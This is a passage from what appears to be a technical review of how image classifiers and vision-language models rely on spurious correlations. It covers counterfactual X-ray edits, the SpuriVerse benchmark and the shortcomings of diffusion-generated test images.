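where Δs and Δd are the changes in the shortcut and in the signs of disease, and a and b are the classifier's sensitivities to them. A good edit has Δd = 0. Otherwise, a classifier that looks only at the heart (a = 0) would appear to rely on the pacemaker.

Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the medical shortcut detectors only on diseased images, so that the detectors couldn't use signs of health as evidence that the shortcut was absent. The mask also reduces the risk. Any remaining error probably doesn't explain the rise in MAD, because all three networks were given the same edited images. The network trained at 50% should have relied most on the disease itself, so unwanted changes to the disease should have raised its MAD the most. These changes could therefore make the increase in MAD with correlation strength look smaller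 than it is.

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows that an edit prompted to remove pneumothorax can also remove the chest drain. Its own method uses two masks, one for the area to edit and one for the area to keep. The generator may make small adjustments outside both masks to keep the image consistent. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that editing a medical finding also shifted features linked to race and sex, and reduces this side effect with more selective guidance.

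Pérez-García and colleagues ran the reverse test, using a mask to preserve the drain while removing the pneumothorax. They made 628 such images, while the real test set had only 16 patients with a drain and no pneumothorax. A classifier trained on biased data was right on 93.3% of the real test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones, so it still reported pneumothorax in most of the X-rays from which the disease had been removed.

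Poor edits could also have caused this drop, for example by leaving traces of the disease. To check, the researchers trained a second classifier on another dataset and taught it to outline both the pneumothorax and the drain. Its accuracy fell 12 points, from 93.7% to 81.7%, compared with 75 points for the first classifier. Poor edits probably explain only a small part of the first classifier's drop. *RoentMod* (2025) also changes the disease instead of the shortcut, but it does so by adding findings to real X-rays. Its results suggest that models trained to diagnose several diseases at once may use shortcuts.

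### Ten correlation strengths

Three correlation strengths give only a rough curve. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used ten in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. Their classifier had to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray. In a PA view the beam enters through the back, usually with the patient standing. In an AP view it enters through the front, often because the patient is too ill to stand. The intended share of effusion cases with a PA view ranged from 50% to 95%. The researchers edited the view with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that learns a path between noise and images.

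As the correlation strength rose from 50% to 95%, the share of effusion predictions that changed with the view rose from 11% to 47%. The effect of ordinary alterations such as flips and small shifts, which served as a control, stayed flat. The researchers describe the rise as monotonic, but a few levels were probably out of order, because the rank correlation between strength and change was 0.94 rather than 1.

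A separate run tested three correlation strengths. The correlation coefficients below are calculated from the published image counts for each combination of view and diagnosis.

| Intended share of effusion cases with a PA view | Correlation between view and effusion | Predictions changed by the view edit | AUC on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12 | 7.0% | 0.841 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 25.3% | 0.816 |
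| 95% | 0.86 | 59.3% | 0.703 |

The correlation grows by similar amounts in the two steps, but the share of changed predictions grows almost twice as much in the second. This resembles the results for pacemakers, although the figure at 95% is uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 20 points across the five cross-validation folds. AUC also fell, but we can't tell from AUC alone whether the view was responsible.

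A separate classifier's effusion predictions matched the original labels in 72.6% of images after edits to view, compared with 82.7% after edits to age. Some of the mismatches are the classifier's own errors, but the view edits probably altered signs of effusion in some images.

Xing and colleagues also added images with the opposite view to the training data. At the strongest correlation, this cut the share of changed predictions from 59.3% to 11.5%, while AUC on real images barely changed. They used differently adapted generators for the training images and the test edits, so that the classifier couldn't do well on the test just by learning one generator's artifacts.

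Neither medical experiment shows what happens between 95% and 100%, where the last exceptions to the correlation disappear. This range probably matters, since ERM did much worse on Waterbirds at 100% than at 95%, and the theorem by LaBonte and Muthukumar also concerns correlations close to 100%.

### Growing shifts without a link between class and context

Accuracy can also fall gradually when there is no spurious correlation. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, used a diffusion-type generator that turns each noise vector into one fixed image. They took the training images from one region of the noise space, R_train, and the test images from another, R_test. The intensity of the shift is the share of the test region that lies outside the training region:

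$$I = 1-\frac{|R_{\text{train}}\cap R_{\text{test}}|}{|R_{\text{test}}|}$$

In one version, the training region is half of a sphere and the test region is the same half, rotated. A rotation of 45° gives an intensity of I = 0.25. All classes use the same regions, so no class has a context of its own. The formula does not account for how densely the images fill each region, so two shifts with the same intensity may not be equally hard.

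The shifted images looked much like the training images, but accuracy fell as the shift intensified. The fall was roughly proportional to the average distance between a test image and its nearest training image. Randomly altering the training images helped, though accuracy still dropped by around 10%. Doubling the number of training images from the same region made almost no difference, but training on images from the whole noise space made the network robust.

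A smooth fall in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a classifier relies on context, because the test images may also be becoming less like the training images. Weng and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the test images fixed and changing only the correlation in training.

### The kind of shortcut matters too

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, varied the strength and kind of shortcut. They pasted pictures of clothing from ten classes onto small photographs. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image, and it matched the class with a probability of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95.

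With ten classes, a strength of 50% is already a substantial correlation, because a random shortcut would match only 10% of the time. In the medical sets of Weng and colleagues, 50% means no correlation. If p is the probability of a match and the mismatches are spread evenly, the correlation between a class and its shortcut in the ten-class case is (10p − 1)/9, which gives 0.44, 0.78 and 0.94 for the three strengths.

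As p rose, a ResNet-18 became more accurate on images with the training correlation and less accurate on images with random shortcuts. This drop was largest for the square and the tint. Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the network on the clothing alone and on the shortcut alone. It was more accurate on the square alone than on the clothing alone at all three values of p. With the background and the tint, it relied mostly on the clothing at p = 0.5, about equally on both at 0.8, and increasingly on the shortcut at 0.95. The same correlation strength can therefore lead to very different reliance on different shortcuts.

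They also tried to reduce reliance by training the network so that heat maps of its important pixels fell on the clothing. This raised the share of the heat map on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Adding pictures of the clothing alone to the training data worked better, with average gains of up to 4.8 points. A prediction that stays the same when a pacemaker is removed is therefore stronger evidence that a classifier ignores the pacemaker than a heat map centred on the heart.

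## SpuriVerse: generated images that test vision-language models on 124 spurious correlations

The web-scale data used to train large vision-language models contains correlations that nobody chose, and annotating them all would be impractical. Researchers can search for suspicious features one class at a time, as Neuhaus and colleagues did when they found the bird feeders, or work backwards from a model's mistakes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), published in the datasets track of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, takes the second approach. Its benchmark, SpuriVerse, covers 124 spurious correlations, compared with two in UrbanCars, each identified from a model's wrong answer about a real image.

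### From a wrong answer to a tested correlation

Yang and colleagues first gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing collections, and it got 11,225 wrong. As an example of the errors they were looking for, they describe an image of a person holding an umbrella on a sunny day. A model asked to name the weather may answer "rainy", even though the sunlight is visible.

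GPT-4o then examined its own errors and named the attributes that might have misled it, such as the umbrella. The prompt described the error as "most likely due to spurious correlation", which encourages the model to give an explanation even when there isn't a good one. This step left 1,717 candidates. People reviewed them all, corrected the suspected attributes where necessary, and kept 194.

For each of the 194, GPT-4o wrote two one-sentence scene descriptions with the same correct answer. In the umbrella case, both would describe a sunny scene, but only one would mention an umbrella. Stable Diffusion generated ten images from each description, and people checked that the images matched. The 3,880 images cost $310.40, at eight cents each, not counting the human work.

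Finally, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the original question for every generated image. If acc_f is the accuracy of model f on one set of ten images, Yang and colleagues kept a correlation when

$$\max_f\,\big[\text{acc}_f(\text{without attribute})-\text{acc}_f(\text{with attribute})\big]\ge 0.3$$

If Gemini answered "sunny" for nine of the ten images without an umbrella and five of the ten with one, the 40-point difference would be enough to keep the umbrella in the benchmark, even if it had no effect on the other two models. For each of the 124 correlations that passed, SpuriVerse contains the original image and the ten generated images that include the attribute, for a total of 1,364 questions.

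The generated images are a weaker control than the edited pairs of X-rays, because the scenes with and without the umbrella also differ in other ways. Each set also has only ten images. If an attribute had no effect and a model got half the images right either way, the model would still get at least three fewer right on the set with the attribute about 13% of the time. With three independent models, at least one would pass the threshold in about a third of such cases. The real share of false positives is probably lower, since models tend to fail on the same images and people had already judged each attribute plausible, but a few of the 124 correlations may still be there by chance.

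Not all of the correlations concern context. About 33% involve objects that often appear together, as when ski poles lead a model to label someone who is walking as skiing. In another 37%, the model answers according to the most prominent thing in the picture, for example a person jumping in the centre when the question is about someone sitting in the corner. A smaller category covers lookalikes, such as a mannequin mistaken for a person, which is closer to a recognition error than to reliance on context.

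### What 15 models scored

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table shows a selection:

| Model | Original images | Generated images with the attribute | Random questions from the same collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
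| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 24.0% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The best score on the original images was 35.0%. It belongs to Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the paper's results table but to other models in the text. In an earlier version of the paper, from June 2025, Yang and colleagues reported a best score of 37.9%, shared by Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. With 124 images, the two best scores are less than four correct answers apart. But Llama-3.2-11B's score fell from 37.9% to 25.3% between the versions, so the ranking of individual models isn't reliable.

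The last column gives accuracy on 1,240 questions drawn at random from the source collections, not on the generated images without the attribute. The 15 models scored between 68% and 85% on these questions. Yang and colleagues say the gap between these scores and the others is due to the spurious attributes. But the random questions are different questions, and nobody selected them for difficulty. The generated images without the attribute would be a much better comparison, because they keep the question and the answer the same. The paper uses them to select the correlations but doesn't report average scores for them.

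### Why 35% isn't a failure rate

Every original image in SpuriVerse comes from a question that GPT-4o had already answered wrong, so the model would probably score low on these questions however well it did overall. GPT-4o answered about 80% of the full set of questions correctly, but only 17.3% of those in SpuriVerse. The fact that it got some of these right suggests that some of its original errors were not consistent.

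These counts show roughly how common the errors were before selection. Of the questions GPT-4o answered, about 0.2% led to the 124 confirmed cases and about 3% to the 1,717 suspected ones. The confirmed cases probably leave out many real errors, because each had to pass several filters, while the suspected cases include many that people rejected. Neither percentage is a failure rate for everyday use, since people's own questions may differ from those in the collections.

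The way the original images were selected also affects comparisons between models. GPT-4o had the lowest score on these images but the third highest of the 15 models on the generated ones. Yang and colleagues point out that the generated scenes are simpler, which should help most models. GPT-4o's gain of 30 points was unusually large, probably also because the original images were ones it had gotten wrong.

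Scores on the generated images are less affected by this, although three of the models were used to select the images. Eight of the 15 models scored below random guessing. GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the three, scored only 24.0%. As with UrbanCars, a score this far below guessing suggests that something led the model to the wrong answer, probably the attribute.

A preference for certain answer options could also push a model's score below chance. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* that option B is correct for more than 60% of SpuriVerse questions, so a program that always chose B would beat all 15 models. When they shuffled the options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 43.4% to 37.5%, while Llama-3.2-11B's hardly changed.

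### Fine-tuning on some correlations and testing on others

Yang and colleagues also asked whether a model can learn to resist spurious correlations in general. They used 70% of the 124 correlations for training, 10% for validation and 20%, or about 25, for testing. They split by correlation, not by image. If the umbrella was in the test set, the model saw none of the umbrella images during fine-tuning, though it might have seen the ski poles. The results are averages over five different splits:

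| Fine-tuned on | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, held-out original images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random questions | Llama-3.2-11B, held-out original images | Llama-3.2-11B, random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Original images | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated images with the attribute | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Random questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
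| Generated images and random questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Fine-tuning on generated images raised Qwen's accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on correlations that weren't in the training data, so the model can't have memorised them. The test used the original images, so the model also hadn't just adapted to Stable Diffusion's style. Fine-tuning on random questions left Qwen's score almost unchanged, so practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the improvement. Fine-tuning on the generated images helped much more than fine-tuning on the original ones, perhaps because there were ten times as many generated images.

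The "unseen" correlations still resemble the training ones. They come from the same six categories and passed the same selection, and in all of them the most tempting answer is wrong. A model could therefore do better by learning to distrust the obvious answer, without getting better at checking the evidence. That would also explain why accuracy fell on random questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that some of the models' ordinary accuracy had come from shortcuts. Qwen's 14-point drop fits both explanations.

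A third possible explanation is that the correct answer is often option B. The published fine-tuning prompt lists the options in their stored order, so a model could learn to favour B, which would help on held-out correlations and hurt on random questions. This can't be the whole explanation, since 78.4% is well above what always choosing B would probably score. But the effect can be large. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B on 641 questions from other collections, and it scored 50.2% on SpuriVerse with the original option order and 40.2% after shuffling.

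Shuffling the answer options might not remove the whole problem. Guessing would score 25% if every question had four options, so a chance level of 40.7% means that many have fewer, and some are yes-or-no questions. In one, the model has to decide whether men near scaffolding are assembling part of a building. The scaffolding suggests "yes", but the answer is "no". If many questions follow this pattern, a model could learn to say "no" more often, wherever that option appears.

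A better control would be to fine-tune a model on the generated images *without* the attribute. These have the same questions and answers, so the model would learn the same answer habits. Any additional gain from training on the images with the attribute would then be good evidence that the model had learned to resist misleading attributes. Adding scenes where the attribute suggests the right answer, such as umbrellas in the rain, would show whether the model had simply learned to discount umbrellas even when they are informative.

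### Improvements without training on SpuriVerse

Yang and colleagues also improved scores by warning models that the image might contain spurious features and asking them to describe these before answering. On the original images, GPT-4o rose from 16.1% to 41.9% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 37.9% to 51.6%. On random questions, GPT-4o lost only about two points and Qwen gained two. These scores should have fallen more if the warning had just made the models reject the obvious answer, so the models seem to have been able to detect more of the relevant evidence than their first answers suggested. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without the warning raised GPT-4o's score on the original images by nine points but didn't help Qwen.

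In VISTA, a system by Ye and colleagues, a language model without access to the image sends a vision model simple questions, such as what is to the left of a sofa. The vision model rejects questions that require inference. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the vision model, VISTA scored 53.8% on the shuffled questions, compared with 37.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone and 47.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with step-by-step reasoning. The language model was trained on the 641 questions from other collections, so VISTA can't have learned SpuriVerse's answer patterns.

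People also read the reasoning for 30 SpuriVerse questions. VISTA's reasoning avoided the spurious attribute in 23 cases, compared with 13 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The sample is small, but it provides evidence about the reasoning as well as the score.

### Newer models and missing objects

Evidence on models from 2026 comes from related tests, most of which check whether a model reports an object that usually accompanies the others in a scene. *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of objects that often appear together in real photographs, such as skateboards and their wheels. An image-editing model erased one object of each pair, and people checked the results. The benchmark has 19,140 questions about the missing objects, based on 1,595 images.

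Qwen3-VL-32B, released in 2025, had the best score, with 64.5% right. Qwen3.5-27B, released in 2026, got 48.0%, so a newer model was not necessarily better at this task. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B got 43.2%. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the best score to 58.9% but raised Qwen3.5-9B's to 47.4%. Zhou and colleagues tested only open models, so these results may not apply to the strongest closed ones.

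The wording of the questions accounts for many of the errors. Across all models, accuracy was 57.8% on direct questions, such as whether there are wheels under the skateboard. It fell to 31.6% on questions that offered a choice between the missing object and something absurd, such as wheels or chicken wings, when the right answer was "neither". Accuracy was highest, at 69.3%, when the question first mentioned that skateboards normally have wheels. This reminder was meant to mislead the models, but it may have signaled that the question was a trick. A low overall score therefore partly reflects the wording of the questions, as well as any expectation that comes from the image. The yes-or-no test by Hosseini and colleagues, which included Qwen3.5, separates these two influences better because it compares images with and without the cue.

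Another way to identify the cause is to look at which wrong answers a model gives. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) uses images that contradict what is usually true. When asked whether something was present, GPT-5 (2025) answered correctly 57.7% of the time, and another 36.5% of its answers matched what is usually true. If those questions allow only "yes" or "no", nearly every error would match it anyway. Counting questions are more informative because many wrong numbers are possible. GPT-5 got only 15.1% of them right, and 84.5% of its answers matched the usual number. This is strong evidence that it relied on what is usually true, which isn't always the same as relying on the surrounding scene.

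Larger models don't reliably avoid errors caused by spurious correlations. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, asked GPT-5 which objects were likely to appear in a scene and used a generator to edit photographs based on its answers. They found that overall model size had little effect, but a larger and better-trained language component reduced errors about co-occurring objects. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) instead paints in an object that rarely appears in the scene. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 CLIP-style models and found that the size and curation of the training data predicted robustness more reliably than other design choices.

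*SpuriVerse*'s fine-tuning used only images in which the attribute was misleading. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses two sets with different roles. In one version, the "retain" set shows the object without its usual context, and the "forget" set shows the context without the object. The simplest form of training solves

$$\min_\theta\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\log P_\theta(\text{right answer})\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log P_\theta(\text{spurious answer})\big]$$

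where λ sets the strength of the forgetting. The first term rewards the model for recognising the object in an unusual place, and the second penalises it for reporting the object because of the context alone. Always answering "no" would do badly on the first term. The paper reports fewer errors from spurious correlations for several models, including Qwen3.5-9B, with overall performance the same or better in most tests.

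## What the generators leave uncontrolled

The benchmarks differ in where their correlations come from, how much of the work they leave to a generator, and who or what checks the results:

| Benchmark or study | Source of the correlation | Context or other spurious feature | Check on the images | Use of generated images | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Designers, 95% | Land or water | Real birds, cut out with masks | None | Worst-group accuracy |
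| Spawrious | Designers, 87–100% | Six landscapes | A caption model looks for "dog" | Training and testing | Accuracy after the pairings change |
| D3S | ImageNet photographs | Ten backgrounds | People checked 20,000 of 120,000 | Testing, and training separate features | Fall in accuracy on new backgrounds |
| MaungMaung and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | Objects or scenery without the class | People rated naturalness | Testing | How often a classifier names the missing object |
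| Weng and colleagues | Designers, 50–100% | Pacemakers, drains, rulers, smiles | A detector for the edited feature | Testing | Change in confidence after an edit |
| Xing and colleagues | Designers, 50–95% | Direction of the X-ray | A separate classifier | Testing, and training in some runs | Predictions changed by an edit |
| SpuriVerse | Web data, found through GPT-4o's errors | Mostly other things in the scene | People | Testing and fine-tuning | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |

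When a designer sets the context with a prompt, the comparison assumes that the prompt changes the context and nothing else. Let c be the class and b the context named in the prompt, O the object's appearance in the finished image, and S its surroundings. The assumption is then

$$P(O \mid c, b) = P(O \mid c) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(S \mid c, b) = P(S \mid b)$$

The first equation means that corgis look the same in the desert as in the snow, apart from random variation. The second means that a prompt for a desert gives the same range of deserts behind every breed. Neither can hold exactly in realistic pictures, because a dog in snow should have snow on its paws. These differences matter when they make the dog harder to recognise or more like another breed.

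### Missing objects and ambiguous names

Generators sometimes leave out the object. In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) used an early version of Stable Diffusion to combine ImageNet classes with 365 kinds of scene. When the prompt named a scene, some of the images lacked the object. The researchers kept these images because a little noise can help training. In a test set, however, a classifier could label such an image correctly only by luck or by using the background.

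The generator can also draw the wrong thing. Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023), in *Diversity and Diffusion*, found that Stable Diffusion v1.5 drew incoherent objects for "hammer", and screws, nuts and bolts for "nail". They traced part of the problem to CLIP, whose text encoder this generator uses. CLIP matched only 14% of real hammer photographs to the word "hammer" over every other class name, compared with an average of 70% across all classes. Other generators that use the same text encoder could therefore have the same fault.

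Ambiguous names cause similar errors. "Papillon" is a dog breed in ImageNet, but Sariyildiz and colleagues got butterflies until they added "toy spaniel" to the prompt. Marwood and colleagues prompted for "drake" and got pictures of the musician instead of a duck. They clarified 105 of the 1,000 class prompts, which raised an ImageNet classifier's accuracy on the generated images from 68.5% to 72.2%. Since only those 105 classes changed, accuracy on them must have risen by about 35 points on average.

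An ambiguous class name distorts results most when the meaning the generator draws depends on the context. A prompt for a crane in a marsh would probably produce a bird, while a prompt for a crane on a building site would probably produce a machine. A classifier that recognised the birds perfectly would then seem to fail when the background changed to a building site.

These examples all come from generators released in 2022. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen open generators from 2022 to 2025, and the later ones generally scored higher on a standard test of whether an image has the requested objects, colours and positions. Missing objects are therefore probably rarer in a benchmark made today than in Spawrious, which used Stable Diffusion v1.4.

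### Newer generators can give less variety

Better prompt-following hasn't brought more variety. Marwood and colleagues measured variety as the average squared distance between an image's CLIP features and the centre of its class. They also trained a classifier on each set of generated images:

| Training images | Variety relative to ImageNet | Accuracy on new images of the same kind | Accuracy on real ImageNet photographs |
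|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, default guidance of 7.5 | 41% | 98.8% | 26.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, guidance of 2.5 | 69% | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| Stable Diffusion, varied prompts | 84% | 81.2% | 45.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | 100% | 80.8% | 80.8% |

A high guidance scale makes the images of a class more alike. The classifier in the first row labels new images from the same generator almost perfectly but misclassifies about three-quarters of real photographs. The high in-distribution scores on Spawrious may partly reflect the same effect, although its prompts are varied too.

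Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that the problem has grown. They generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes with every generator and trained a ResNet-50 on each set. When the prompt was just the class name, classifiers trained on images from newer generators tended to do worse on real photographs. Object detectors also declined steeply. Their average precision, a detection score out of 100, was 20.2 after training on real photographs, 11.9 with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), and 3.1 with images from Qwen-Image (2025).

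Detailed captions recovered some of the variety but did little for fine texture. The captions also described real photographs, which a benchmark designer may not have. Remaking Spawrious with a newer generator would therefore probably correct some images that show the wrong breed, but it might also make the dogs look more alike.

Low variety can also make a test too easy. In the same experiments, classifiers trained on real photographs did comparatively well on the generated images. If every hummingbird is large, sharp and centred, a classifier can recognise the bird with little help from the feeder. Its score would then understate how much it relies on context in ordinary photographs, where the bird may be small or half hidden.

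### "Without a dog"

Tests of context often require images without something that usually accompanies the object. For example, *ASPIRE* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2023) notes that Stable Diffusion usually includes dogs when prompted only for a "dog sled", and that adding "without a dog" to the prompt often makes no difference.

This fault has lasted. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, tested six generators on pairs of prompts, such as one that puts an ambulance on a country road and one that says there is no ambulance there. If R⁺ and R⁻ are the average confidence of automatic checkers that the item is present in the two images, the score is

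$$\text{NSI} = R^{+} - R^{-}$$

A generator that always followed its prompt would score 1. On the same prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093, while the three open generators averaged 0.027. FLUX.2 scored highest among the open generators, at 0.038.

The automatic checkers make these scores look worse than they should, because they rarely report very high or very low confidence. The human ratings are easier to interpret. In images from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, people still saw the item that the prompt negated 87.3% of the time. Some of these items are properties, such as whether a lamp is lit, so the figure for whole objects alone may differ.

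A text encoder trained to understand negation isn't enough by itself to make an image generator follow negated prompts reliably. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), which has 4,800 prompts with negated objects, properties and relations, such an encoder raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%.

None of this applies directly to the separate negative prompt in Spawrious. SpuriVerse avoids negation by leaving the umbrella out of the description. That works for umbrellas, but a generator may add the omitted item anyway, as the dog sled example shows.

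### Correlations in the generator's own training data

The dogs appear because the generator learned from pictures in which sleds and dogs go together. It could learn in the same way that dogs in snow have thick fur. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, describe how this happens when a generator receives a class c and another attribute b. Ordinary training counts each combination as often as it occurs, so rare combinations have little influence and the generator may distort them. To make the two independent, training would have to weight each example by

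$$w(c,b) = \frac{P(c)}{P(c \mid b)}$$

If corgis made up 2% of all dog pictures but only 0.1% of those in deserts, each picture of a corgi in a desert would need a weight of 20. Sakurai and Yamanishi use such weights to fine-tune an existing generator instead of retraining it. They tested the method on artificial data, law-school records and online comments, so their results support the mechanism but don't show how much it affects images of animals in landscapes.

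Marwood and colleagues generated 1,200 images for each school bus prompt and counted how many had CLIP features closer to the average school bus than to any other class. The share was 92.5% for "school bus", 90.7% for a purple school bus, and 88.2% for a purple school bus in a jungle. The jungle may have made the generator draw less typical buses. But CLIP's features describe the whole image, so the trees alone could explain the drop from 90.7% to 88.2%. Cropping each image to the bus would help separate the two explanations.

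The clearest example is still the chest drain that can disappear along with the collapsed lung, as Pérez-García and colleagues showed.

### How a leak changes the score

Suppose a benchmark's training images show corgis on grass, and its test images are meant to show them in the desert. One classifier uses only the dog and gets 95% of well-drawn corgis right, but only 50% of badly drawn ones. Another uses only the background. When prompted for grass, the generator draws every corgi well and on grass. When prompted for desert, it draws 40% of the corgis badly and, independently, puts 20% of all the corgis on grass.

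| Classifier | Grass | Desert, perfect generator | Desert, this generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the dog | 95% | 95% | 77% |
| Looks only at the background | 100% | 0% | 20% |

In an invented example, one classifier loses 18 points even though it doesn't use the background, so it looks more reliant on context than it is. A second gains 20 points because some of the test images still have the old background, so it looks less reliant than it is. The gap between them shrinks from 95 points to 57. Both faults could occur in the same test set, and an average score wouldn't reveal either.

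A subtler leak can enter through the training images. If the generator gives corgis on grass shorter legs than corgis elsewhere, a classifier may learn to identify corgis by their very short legs. It would then fail on corgis in the desert even though it never used the grass. Swapping the background behind the same dog wouldn't reproduce this failure.

### What each check would catch

People can catch badly drawn dogs and wrong backgrounds, but they are less likely to notice that corgis in one setting have slightly longer legs on average. Even a simpler judgement can be unreliable. When Gautam and colleagues asked nine people how clearly an item was present, agreement was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

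Object detectors and other automatic checkers cost much less, but they may make the same mistakes as the generator. A checker trained on images where dogs often appear near sleds could report a dog that isn't there. *NegT2IBench* similarly warns that vision-language models can report forbidden items that are absent. Gautam and colleagues compared their automatic labels with human ones, using five categories such as "always present" and "suppressed when negated". The labels agreed 42% of the time, barely more than expected by chance given how unevenly they were spread across the categories.

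To find changes in the object itself, a researcher could cut out the dogs and train a classifier on the cut-outs alone. If it recognises corgis from snow scenes better than corgis from desert scenes, the generator has changed the dogs. Another classifier could be trained to predict the original landscape from the cut-out dog. With six equally common landscapes, as in Spawrious, random guessing would score 17%. A much higher score would mean that the dog carries information about its surroundings, although some of that could be ordinary lighting. Both tests would be practical on Spawrious, because SAM 3 found the dog in nearly every image.

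A control can also use whole images. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes ImageNet classifiers that predicted the wrong class for a clearly visible object because of something added to the scene. On generated images without the addition, they did about as well as usual on those classes, so the errors weren't simply due to the images being generated. The control can't rule out that adding to the prompt also changed how the generator drew the main object.

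Repeating the test with a second generator would catch faults specific to one generator. If classifiers fail on desert corgis from both, a quirk in how one generator draws them is a less likely cause. But two generators trained on similar web pictures may both have had few corgis in deserts among their training images, so matching results from the two are weaker evidence than results on real photographs would be.

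### Using diffusion to repair the training data

The same generators can also supply the combinations of class and context that a training set lacks, but simply generating more images doesn't help. When Ghosh and colleagues added images from an ordinary augmentation method to Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 74.4% to 71.8% because the new images repeated the dataset's existing correlation.

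The ASPIRE method first looks for the features an ERM classifier depends on. It captions images that the classifier gets right and has GPT-4 list the objects and background in each. It then erases one object at a time or replaces the background. If the prediction becomes wrong, ASPIRE flags the removed object or background as possibly spurious. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on edited images for the three features flagged most often in each class, then generates new training images. This avoids the problem with "without a dog", because the generator learns from pictures of sleds with no dogs.

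*DDB* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) introduces Diffusion Driven Balancing, which keeps the background and repaints the animal, turning a landbird in a forest into a waterbird in the same forest. The method discarded 38% of the images it generated for Waterbirds. In MetaShift, where dogs usually appear with benches or bikes and cats with beds or sofas, it discarded 75% of its dog-to-cat images, often because the original dog was tiny or missing.

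The filter that selects which images to keep has a weakness, which is that it uses the original ERM classifier. The repainted image must lower that classifier's confidence in the old class below its usual level, and the repainted area must contribute enough to the new prediction. A good image of a waterbird in a forest could fail this test because the classifier still relies on the forest. The filter helps overall, though, as worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.0% with it and 91.3% without it.

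*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) keeps the animal in each training image and repaints the background. FLUX.1-Fill makes four versions of each image, and the method pastes the original animal back into each version so that it stays the same. An object detector filters out versions where it can't detect the animal. The network first learns to give similar features to the same animal on different backgrounds, then trains with GroupDRO.

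The table shows worst-group accuracy for ERM alone and then with each method, as its own developers report it:

| Method | What the generator changes | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPIRE, added to ERM | The whole image | 74.4% → 78.7% | – |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | The animal | 74.6% → 93.0% | 67.0% → 81.2% |
| Generative randomisation, with GroupDRO | The background | 70.8% → 92.5% | 61.3% → 81.7% |

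The generated images account for only part of these gains. In Yadav and colleagues' experiments, GroupDRO without generated images reached 91.6% on Waterbirds, so the full method added less than a point. GroupDRO with the generated images but without the feature-matching step reached 89.6%. Ghosh and colleagues likewise found that ASPIRE raised GroupDRO only from 91.4% to 92.8%. On MetaShift, where GroupDRO alone scored 67.1%, generative randomisation made a much larger difference.

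The ranking of the two newer methods is also uncertain. Yadav and colleagues measured Diffusion Driven Balancing at 88.4% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on MetaShift, several points below its developers' figures.

ASPIRE's largest gain was on Hard ImageNet, where it raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 12.6% to 50.1%. The dataset has 15 classes with strong spurious features, and its training data had no images without those features. Three people collected the 750 test images and checked one another's choices. Because these images weren't generated, the classifier couldn't have improved just by adapting to Stable Diffusion's style.

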